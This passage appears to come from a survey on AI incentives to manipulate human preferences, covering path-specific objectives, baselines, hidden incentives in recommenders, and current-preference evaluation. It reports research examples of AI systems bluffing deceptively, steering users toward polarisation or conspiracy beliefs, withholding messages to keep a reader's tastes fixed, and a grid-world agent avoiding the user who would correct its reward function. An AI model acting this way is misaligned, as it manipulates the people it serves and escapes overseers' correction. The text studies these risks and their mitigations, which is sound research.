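One problem with penalising the recommender for turning a moderate reader partisan is that the penalty has to be large enough. If the recommender loses 25 clicks from its score, polarising posts score 45 and balanced posts score higher. If it loses 15, polarising posts score 55 and the recommender goes back to showing them. Somebody has to decide how many clicks to deduct for a change of opinion, and designers of a system with delicate state cannot write that kind of reward. The path-specific objective does not require anyone to set this number.

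A penalty also creates an incentive. If the score falls whenever a reader's opinions differ from those she started with, a directed path runs from the posts through her opinions to the score. When her friends start persuading her of something, the recommender can raise its score by choosing posts to talk her out of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish between agents that do not intend to affect the delicate state, agents that try to avoid affecting it, and agents that try to keep it constant. Only the first kind can be indifferent when people change for their own reasons.

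Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty for changing the person discourages harmful side effects. Which approach is safer depends on whether the designer is more worried about a system that has an incentive to change people or one that changes them as a side effect.

### What experiments cannot measure

The recommender's choice depends on the 40 clicks from a reader who is still moderate, the one number that nobody can observe. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because they combine what would happen under two incompatible actions. Pearl gives the example of aspirin, where measuring such a quantity directly would mean testing the same patients both with and without the drug.

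For a single decision, it is sometimes possible to combine two experiments. One shows people the default posts and records the resulting opinions, *z*. The other measures clicks on the candidate posts at each opinion. The estimate is then

$$E[\,U_{Z_{\bar a},a}\,] = \sum_z E[\,U \mid do(a,z)\,]\; P(z \mid do(\bar a))$$

This is correct only if knowing the opinion a person would hold under the default posts doesn't further help us predict how they would respond to the candidate posts if their opinion were fixed at a given value.

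An invented case shows how this can fail. Suppose half of readers are moderate after seeing balanced posts and the other half are partisan. Polarising posts get 40 clicks from any reader who is moderate. They get 50 from a partisan reader of the first kind and 90 from a partisan reader of the second, an average of 70. Even if experimenters could set people's opinions at random, the formula would give half of 40 plus half of 70, which is 55. The true figure is half of 40 plus half of 90, or 65, because the readers who become partisan after balanced posts are also those whose clicks depend most on being partisan. If the experimenters can tell the two kinds apart beforehand, they can get the right answer by applying the formula to each kind separately. Pearl gives general conditions under which such a correction works, but Steen and Vansteelandt stress that no study design can confirm the independence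 assumption that remains after it.

The problem is usually worse when the system makes several decisions in a row. Suppose today's posts affect whether a user comes back tomorrow. Coming back affects tomorrow's clicks, a route the score should count. It also affects the user's later preferences, because only users who come back see more posts, and the score should ignore that route. Calculating the score therefore requires knowing both whether a user would return under the candidate posts and whether the same user would return under the default.

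Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like this a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take one value along one route and a different value along another. They proved that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if the diagram contains such a variable, but can if it contains none and no hidden factor influences two of the variables.

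Their proof uses two models that agree on every possible experiment. Retold for returning users, each model has three equally common kinds of people:

| Kind of user | First model: default posts → candidate posts | Second model: default posts → candidate posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays away → returns | Returns → returns |
| 2 | Returns → stays away | Returns → stays away |
| 3 | Returns → stays away | Stays away → stays away |

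In both models, two thirds of users return after the default posts and one third after the candidate posts, so randomly assigning users to one or the other will give the same results in each model. Suppose the final outcome is a failure only if the user stays away in both versions and a fair coin lands tails. The probability of failure is then 0 in the first model, where nobody stays away in both versions, and 1/6 in the second, where the third kind of user does.

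In a recommender or chatbot that acts repeatedly, the robust state at the next step is a recanting witness whenever it affects both later rewards and later delicate states. Recent statistical work has not removed this obstacle. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which repeated treatments act through several variables, but its central result assumes that no variable has to respond to conflicting treatments. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies effects that do involve such a variable, but requires stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

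One such assumption is that all influences are linear. Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can then be found even with a recanting witness. Designers can instead use a simulator, where they know every background fact. They can run the same simulated user twice, once with the default posts and once with the candidate posts, and get the number they need directly. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective this way.

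A simulator shifts the difficulty to whoever builds it, who must specify how real people respond. No experiment could show which of the two models in the table is the better simulator, yet they would give different scores. The guarantee about incentives is more robust than the score. As long as the inserted value doesn't depend on the system's action, the system has no incentive to influence the delicate state, even if the estimate is wrong. A wrong estimate does still affect which posts the system chooses, because it scores them for a reader who would never have existed.

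### Drawing the line around the person

The designers first need a diagram, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide reality into variables. For example, it is hard to say where a taste for a programme ends and a habit of watching it begins. If the diagram has one node for both, the score must either count both or ignore both.

The designers also need to observe the delicate state, at least in part, and beliefs and preferences are hard to observe. Alice and Bob would need different inserted values even though their click records are identical. The system doesn't have to observe all of the delicate state if the designers know the rest and do the calculation for it. But if a platform has only click data, its designers have no more information about that state than its recommender does.

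Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. In a recommender simulation taken from other researchers' work, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyalty by being good but should not try to alter tastes. Someone worried about compulsive use might well treat loyalty as delicate too.

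Protecting too much also has a drawback, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund measured in two small games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). In the first, a signaller who is strong nine times out of ten decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the decision attacks only if the signaller seems weak. Without any safeguard, a weak signaller learns to bluff by defending. When trained with a path-specific objective that ignored its effect on the opponent's decision, the signaller learned to retreat when weak, which is the honest policy.

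In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to a partner, who has to guess the number. The signaller usually scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the partner guesses wrongly in a particular way. The signaller can score only by influencing its partner, so the path-specific objective removed the reward for telling the truth as well as the reward for lying, and the signaller learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got honest reports from a different method, called shielding, which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects those that fail. The check tries every possible situation, which is practical in a game this small but may not be in realistic ones. It also needs a definition of deception. The path-specific objective needs only a list of arrows to ignore, so it can't distinguish deception from persuasion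 or teaching, which act through the same arrow.

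## Choosing the baseline: how the person would have changed otherwise

A path-specific objective scores an action as if it had not changed the person, so the designers need to know how the person would have changed without it. For a single post shown this afternoon, they can assume that the reader stays as she is. Over a year she will change anyway, for example because of an election or because her friends take up cycling. The value the designers use for her is therefore a forecast, and it depends on the baseline, which is the default they choose to forecast from.

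A different forecast can reverse the recommender's choice. In the invented table of clicks, balanced posts get 50 clicks from a moderate reader and 30 from a partisan one, while polarising posts get 40 and 70. Suppose the designers expect a fraction *p* of moderate readers to turn partisan before the election even if they see only balanced posts, but can't tell which ones. The expected clicks per reader are then 50 − 20*p* for balanced posts and 40 + 30*p* for polarising posts, which are equal when *p* is 0.2. If the designers assume that nobody will change, the recommender shows balanced posts. If they forecast that 30% will change, it shows polarising posts, because it expects 49 clicks from those and 44 from balanced ones. Neither forecast gives the recommender an incentive to make anyone partisan, but under the second its posts turn the other 70% partisan too.

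### Three ways to fill in the person

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines. In the table, *z* is the delicate state, *s* is the robust state, and the designers need a value for the person *n* steps after the present time *t*. The last row gives the ordinary objective for comparison.

| Baseline | Inserted value | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A draw from $p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, the states that a default policy $\bar\pi$ would lead to | A trusted policy and a simulator |
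| State | A draw from $\hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$, a rule for how the state usually changes | Knowledge of how people usually change |
| Fixed | $z_t$, the present state | A record of the person now |
| None | A draw from $p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, the states that the agent's own policy leads to | Nothing extra |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. It is also the most demanding, because the simulator has to reproduce the whole system, including its users. A neutral default policy can also be hard to find. A feed of random posts could still change the people who see it, and a medical adviser may have no neutral wording available.

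With a state baseline, the designers don't have to simulate the platform. They can instead assume a rule for how people change, for example that interest in a favourite topic grows a little each week. But if they fit the rule to records of people who used last year's recommender, it will include that recommender's effects on them, and the new system will be scored as if those effects were natural.

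The fixed baseline needs the least information and works when the person changes little over the period the score covers. It works less well over longer periods. For example, a system that used it to plan a teenager's reading for the next five years would choose every book to suit her as she is today.

### Keeping the agent's action out of the forecast

Whichever baseline the designers choose, the incentive returns if the inserted value depends on the action being scored or on its consequences, because the action can then affect its own score by changing the person. This could happen by accident if a platform asks users about their interests every evening and inserts the answers when it scores that morning's posts. The morning's posts have already influenced those answers, even though the baseline looks fixed.

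Adding up scores over time can have the same effect. In the ice-cream example, the short path scores 10 once the person is in the river. A training algorithm that credited barging with that 10 would rate it above the long path, so the agent would learn to barge. To avoid this, the designers must score everything that happens after the agent barges as if the person were still on the path.

Farquhar and colleagues add that the inserted value should not depend on the policy the system is currently learning, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. Taylor's rule had a similar circularity, since it used the system's own policy to set the channel.

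### A simulated platform whose users drift

Farquhar and colleagues tested the baselines in a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes, such as a recommender changing its own users.

The simulated platform has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step it draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear, and a small neural network chooses the top article by predicting what the user will click on. That user type then becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the article. Its interest in that type of article always rises slightly, and the simulation then rescales all of the type's interests to keep their overall size constant. Krueger and colleagues based the rule about interests on the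 illusory truth effect, the finding that people judge a claim to be more accurate when they have seen it before.

The network learns only to predict the current click, so its training doesn't reward it for making later users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, meaning that the learner could perform better but behaves as if it couldn't.

They then added an outer training loop, called population-based training. Twenty networks learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the platform. Every ten steps, the outer loop compares their accuracy and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A network whose recommendations have narrowed its users' tastes can predict those users more easily, so it tends to score well and get copied. Each network's own training still ignores the later effects of its recommendations, but the selection between networks rewards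 them for changes they made to their users several steps earlier.

With the outer loop, the networks became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. Better predictions might have caused the extra drift by themselves, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop caused more drift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive.

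A simpler test isolates the effect by having an agent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent trained only on its present reward should never cooperate. Agents trained without an outer loop almost never did, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

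Some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, so the outer loop's longer view can't be the whole explanation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago and is collecting the benefit of that earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating now look better than it is. The same correlation can mislead an agent with no outer loop. A Q-learner set to ignore all future reward learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though its starting point was chosen to encourage the effect. Designers therefore can't assume that a system will behave short-sightedly just because its planning horizon is set to one step.

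### Swapping environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop should no longer favour the learner that made the sacrifice. In the cooperation test, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations compared at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

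Krueger and colleagues found no significant effect on the speed or extent of drift when they combined swapping with population-based training on the simulated platform. They think the method is unsuitable there because, after a few hundred steps, users in different copies want different articles, so the best recommendations also differ.

Farquhar and colleagues describe swapping as a rough policy baseline, in which users influenced by other networks stand in for users this network has not influenced. Swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because a network eventually returns to users it has already encountered. The stand-in users also drift further and further from the people they are supposed to represent. A proper policy baseline would start again from the actual user at each decision.

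In the paper's own runs, swapping looked successful early on but ended with more drift than using no remedy. The constant changes of environment slowed learning at first, and a recommender that predicts poorly shows users their favourite topics less often. Later, the variety made the networks more accurate because they were less likely to overfit to one set of users. The more accurate networks showed people their favourites repeatedly, and each showing strengthened the taste.

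### What the baselines did to drift

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 random seeds for 2,000 steps each, with ten recommendations at every step. They changed only the score that the outer loop uses to decide which networks to copy, calculating it as if users had the baseline's preferences. The fixed baseline used users' preferences at the start of the run. For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

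All three versions led to less drift in preferences by the end of training than the ordinary score did. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The change had little effect on accuracy or on the drift in loyalty, which the designers had deliberately left unprotected. Calculating the new score added less than 15% to training time.

None of the baselines stopped the drift, because the drift doesn't depend on an incentive. Users' preferences in this simulation are not stable in the previous section's sense. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so a recommender that predicts well will strengthen their existing tastes whether or not it gains from doing so.

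Even a recommender that chose articles at random made users' interests drift somewhat. If every type of article appears equally often and each showing adds the same amount of interest, users' interests gradually even out. The policy baseline therefore inserted people whose interests a random feed had been evening out, rather than people who had used no recommender.

The choice of baseline can matter, even though the three performed similarly here. This was one simulation, and its designers had written the rule for how people change. In the election example, the choice between a fixed baseline and a forecast of 30% determines which posts everyone sees.

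### Inferring preferences from choices

Outside a simulation, nobody can read a user's preferences directly, so a forecast has to start from behaviour. In their work on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a formula that links what people want to what they pick. The chance of picking an item is proportional to *e* raised to the product of the item's value to the user and a factor for how consistently the user chooses. If that factor is 1 and a user shown equal numbers of cycling and politics posts picks cycling three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. Cycling is therefore worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more to that user than politics.

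Preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on the lists users saw and the items they picked. The network estimates each user's preferences at the next step, and the choice model turns that estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they generate a list it would show, draw a simulated choice, add both to the user's history and repeat.

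They would ideally define a natural shift as the change in a user who could see and take in all the available content. No such user exists, so they use the shift that would occur under a recommender that shows random lists.

The method was tested on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle and began near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could score higher by moving them towards those points. The table gives the results for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The last two columns show how the same chosen items score under users' initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed naturally.

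| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded for all three columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but with items that its users would on average have disliked if their preferences had shifted naturally. Rewarding it for all three columns fixed this. Engagement then fell by 30%, to below the level of the short-sighted recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight.

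Those figures rely on full knowledge of the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the ordinary long-horizon recommender inside their learned model, its estimated value by natural preferences was 1.48, while the true value was −1.83. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a platform could have used them to choose between the two. But the worse recommender appeared mildly good for users when it was bad for them.

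The method also depends on the choice model. Carroll and colleagues found that a wrong choice model predicts choices less well, so designers can check the model against real data. But this check wouldn't distinguish Alice from Bob, the students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons. If they also saw the same lists, the network would estimate the same preferences for both.

### Experiments on real users

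A real platform can randomly assign users to different feeds and compare how the groups change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and is an obvious candidate for a default policy.

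People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged and more conservative in their views on policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change significantly. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on people's views.

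Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by the accounts that people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. Among people who began on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm left them with chronological feeds containing 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. (Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from the rest in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.)

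A designer who uses today's chronological feed as the baseline will therefore build in some of the algorithm's past influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes another route for this influence, which is that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through recommendations and then shared. The baseline may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would lower engagement on average but raise it in about a third of months.

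Other experiments use different defaults. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), with 9,386 users, left its control group on their usual algorithmic feeds, so its comparisons show the effect of changing the algorithm, not what people would be like without one. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) comes closer to a random recommender, because it gave the treatment group recommendations based on the profiles of randomly selected users. The posts this group saw were also less popular than the control group's, so randomising the feed changed more than how well posts matched users' tastes.

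Data on random items in an ordinary feed are easier to collect but less useful here. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses nearly 900,000 cases in which a video platform inserted a random video into a user's normal recommendations. Such data can show how people respond to a video the algorithm didn't choose for them, but not how their tastes would develop on a random feed, because everyone in the data was also using the normal one.

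A lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in preferences. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a temporary campaign on a platform left users more engaged after it ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed what it showed them. Anyone who inferred preferences from engagement alone could have mistaken this for a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues' method is less prone to this mistake because it accounts for what each user was offered.

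These experiments compare groups, whereas a path-specific objective needs a forecast for each person. The X experiment shows that the average user's opinions depend on the feed, but it doesn't show which users would have changed their minds anyway.

### When the forecast is right

Even a perfect forecast may be a poor standard for judging what a system does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define natural change as what would happen if the system always took a do-nothing action. They acknowledge that such an action can be hard to identify in practice, and say designers should be especially cautious about influence in those cases.

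They then consider a system that scores each outcome by the preferences the person would have had by that time under natural change. If several are possible, the score averages over them by probability:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here θ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an outcome, $R_\theta$ is the reward as judged by someone in that state, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. One drawback is that natural change isn't always for the best. A tutor scored this way would get no credit for a love of mathematics that the pupil would not have developed alone.

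The other drawback is that the system may still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but never pursues it, and he would go on dreaming if left alone. An assistant that judges outcomes by this natural preference will encourage him to write, and once he lives as a poet he will hate it. The assistant forecasts his natural preference correctly and gains nothing from the change in his actual preferences, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. But it does have an impact incentive, because every optimal policy changes them as a side effect.

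Carroll and colleagues also consider ruling out any policy that alters how a person's preferences would naturally change. This rule would protect Derek, but in most of their examples it rules out every policy except doing nothing.

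## Judging outcomes by the preferences the person has now

Current-preference evaluation scores every outcome by the preferences the person has now, so it doesn't need a forecast of how the person would have changed. Such forecasts are difficult, and even a correct one can lead a system to make someone miserable.

Everitt and colleagues, in their paper on reward tampering, trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could change any part of their own code. Such an agent could rewrite its reward function, the code that turns the state of the world into a reward, so that it always returned the highest possible number. Schmidhuber's solution was to have the agent judge its plans with the reward function it has while planning. That function gives a low score to a future in which the agent has rewritten its reward function and done no work.

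### Planning around a change of goals

At step *k*, an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

while an agent that uses current-preference evaluation maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in use at that step, and *m* is the last step. The ordinary learner can raise its score by changing the future reward function $\Theta_t$, but the other agent can't change $\Theta_k$, because it is already in place when the agent chooses.

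The agent repeats this calculation at every step with its current reward function, so it may undo its own work if that function changes. Researchers call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. If the reward function switches from rewarding rocks to rewarding diamonds halfway through, the agent may bring in rocks and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

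Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by whether they account for future changes to their reward function when they plan. A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later self will serve a different reward function if the current one changes. A "TI-ignoring" agent chooses each action as if it would serve its current function to the end, although at each step it actually serves whatever function it has then.

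The difference matters when the reward function contains a mistake. In one version of the grid world, the user wants diamonds but the agent starts with a reward for rocks. The user corrects the error if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the settings to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
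| TI-considering | Avoids both the user and the settings | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves the settings alone and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user because a correction would make it collect diamonds later, and diamonds are worth nothing under its current reward function. In the causal diagram, a path runs from the agent's present action to its later reward function, then to its later actions, and then to outcomes scored by its current reward function. The TI-ignoring agent's calculation omits the link from the later reward function to the later actions, which breaks the path.

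The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would generally try to protect their goals from change. Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a TI-considering agent. They also suggest that the training algorithm may determine which kind of agent a designer gets. Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring agents because it values each state by the best action available there. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that uses the action the agent actually takes next, may produce TI-considering agents.

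### A reader whose tastes may change

The same distinction applies when a person's preferences replace the reward function. Suppose an assistant picks a book each week for a reader who currently rates crime novels at 10 and poetry at 2. A friend has invited her to a poetry evening, and attending it would reverse the two ratings. The assistant handles her messages, so it can pass on the invitation or withhold it.

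A TI-considering assistant predicts that if she goes, it will spend the next four weeks picking poetry. By her present ratings those four books are worth 8, while four crime novels are worth 40. It therefore buries the invitation. A TI-ignoring assistant calculates as if it would pick crime novels either way, gets 40 for both options, and has no reason to interfere. (An ordinary learner, which uses her ratings at the time of reading, would also score 40 either way. But if she would come to rate poetry at 11, it would have a reason to push her to go.)

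For someone who may want to change her mind, the TI-ignoring assistant is clearly better. The TI-considering one, however, would also protect her preferences from accidents and from manipulation by other people. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

Neither assistant will honor a person's earlier request if it conflicts with her new preferences. Carroll and colleagues, in the work that defines natural change, describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If her preferences really have changed, both kinds of assistant will place the order, because both now score outcomes by the new preferences. The TI-considering assistant differs only in that it would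 have tried to stop her preferences from changing.

A TI-ignoring assistant also does not prepare for predictable changes. For example, it might give away the reader's poetry books on the morning of the poetry evening.

### People act on their preferences

Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two conditions, one of which is that the function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. In their example of a function that isn't private, an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

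Code on a computer may satisfy this condition, but a person's preferences almost never do, because people act on them. Suppose the reader chooses two of the four books herself. If she goes to the poetry evening, she will choose poetry, and the TI-ignoring assistant expects a total of 24 instead of 40 by her present ratings. It ignores how her new tastes would affect its own choices, but it still accounts for how they would affect hers, so now it too has a reason to bury the invitation.

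Carroll and colleagues describe a simulated cooking game in which a human and a robot make soup together. At first the human enjoys only delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that scores the game by the human's initial preferences has an incentive to block the human's way to the pot, because a human who never delivers an onion to the pot will never start to prefer onions and will keep delivering soups.

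Scoring outcomes by a person's present preferences can also give a system an incentive to change those preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, which they call somewhat implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one fewer than he aims for. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, and he then drinks two. By his original preferences this is perfect, and the score rises from −1 to 0. By his new preferences the same outcome scores −5, because he is falling short of his aim and worrying about it.

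The other condition is that the reward function covers only states of the world and not the reward function itself. People's preferences violate this condition too. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a system that scores outcomes by that wish has a direct incentive to change her cravings. She wants that change, so removing the incentive would work against her wishes.

### A recommender with a frozen model of its user

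Everitt and colleagues proposed a version of current-preference evaluation for recommender systems in the paper that introduced the recommendation diagram. The designers train a separate model to predict what a user with the original opinions would click on. The recommender earns reward for the clicks this model predicts rather than the real user's clicks. This amounts to a fixed baseline for the user's opinions, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them, although its posts still change them.

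A sequence of five links shows what this changes. Each link appears at the bottom of the previous post, and the user leaves the site if she doesn't click. She clicks on a cat link 50% of the time. She clicks on her first panda link only 40% of the time, but after reading one panda post she is fascinated and clicks on every later panda link.

With five cat links, the expected number of clicks is 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. With five panda links, 40% of users click on the first and then on all the others, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2. So an ordinary recommender shows pandas. Showing one cat link and then four panda links would give only 1.3, because half of the users would leave before they saw a panda.

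| Links | Clicks from real users | Clicks predicted with opinions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Five cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The frozen model treats every panda link as if the user had never read about pandas, so it predicts 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66 clicks. The recommender now shows cats. It gives up more than half of the possible clicks because the prediction leaves out the extra clicks that the fascination would produce. But if the first panda link had a 55% chance of a click, the recommender would show pandas even with the frozen model, and it would create the fascination as a side effect.

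The method depends on a good estimate of the original opinions, which is hard to get from click records. Suppose a platform shows a panda link to 100 users, and 40 click on it. It then shows those 40 users four more panda links each, and they click on all of them. That makes 200 clicks on 260 links, a rate of 77%. A model trained on all these records would rate pandas well above cats. The designers would then be judging outcomes by opinions the system had already changed, and the recommender would go back to showing pandas.

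Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own. In the panda example, this means using only the first link each user saw, which gives the correct rate of 40% but discards 160 of the 260 observations. A real platform would lose far more data, since its users see thousands of posts. The platform also has too few records of any one user to estimate her opinions precisely, so it has to pool clicks from similar users. Pooling makes it harder to separate what users thought before seeing a set of posts from what they thought afterwards.

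A frozen model of the user's preferences becomes less suitable as the user changes, so the designers must also decide when to update it. If they update it every month, each month's recommender will start from preferences that earlier recommenders helped to form. It has no incentive to change next month's preferences, but it will cater to a fascination with pandas once that appears in the user's record.

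A person's current preferences can be hard to determine even when no AI system has influenced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session, and six of the pairs came up repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Some participants seem to have simplified their reasoning over time, considering fewer facts about the patients. Other participants' answers varied without a clear pattern, perhaps because of tiredness or lapses of attention.

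Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but not an answer someone gave because they were tired. Choices alone don't reveal the difference, so a preference model frozen after one session may preserve answers the person gave while not paying attention. The questions can also affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies using this effect deliberately, so that people's answers fit the model that learns from them.

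### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Current-preference evaluation stipulates that the person's present self is the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare this choice with the alternatives using the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, has a single reward function, whereas the dynamic-reward version has one for each condition the person's mind might be in. The system's actions can change the person's mind as well as the outside world.

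If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system should follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that someone has to decide which of those reward functions to satisfy.

The main example is a recommender that can show a user conspiracy theories. The next day, he is a believer if it did and a non-believer if it didn't. He rates each day as follows.

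| User's state | No conspiracy content | Conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Non-believer | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose he starts as a non-believer and the system plans for five days. If it scores each day by the preferences he has on that day, leaving him alone earns 50. Showing him conspiracies every day earns −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other four, a total of 300, so the best policy is to convert him. Over two days, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20, so conversion is the better policy only when the system plans for three days or more.

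If the system instead scores all five days by his initial preferences, conversion earns −500 and leaving him alone still earns 50. If it scores them by his final preferences, conversion earns 500, because once converted he approves even of the first day. Under final preferences, conversion earns more than leaving him alone even if the system plans for only one day.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column gives the best five-day policy for this user.

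| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Conspiracy content? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Always | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Always | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Never | Can lock in early preferences or make the person unhappy |
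| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Never | Gives no credit for improving on natural change, and can still alter the person |
| Constrained real-time | Those the person has at that step, provided that the system doesn't alter their natural course | Never | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, counting only the present step | Never | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
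| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Requires the designers to pick the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Never | Often permits only inaction |

Their own proposal, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), permits a policy only if every possible self would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. It therefore allows influence that all the selves agree on. In the conspiracy example there is none, because any conspiracy content makes things worse for the non-believer, so the system must stay inactive.

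Most of the objectives give an acceptable answer in the table, but this depends on what the user believes at the start. If he already believes in conspiracy theories, scoring by his initial preferences means showing him conspiracies every day. If he then lost his belief, the system would work to restore it, because it would still be scored by the preferences he had as a believer. Asking him for his preferences again every so often might not help, since a believer will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the outset. If the patient endorses unhealthy thought patterns at that time, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

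The problem may extend to whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants that target a user's inferred current preferences, because these assistants fail to account for changes in the user or in society. It analyses a population of people who differ and influence one another, rather than a single user.

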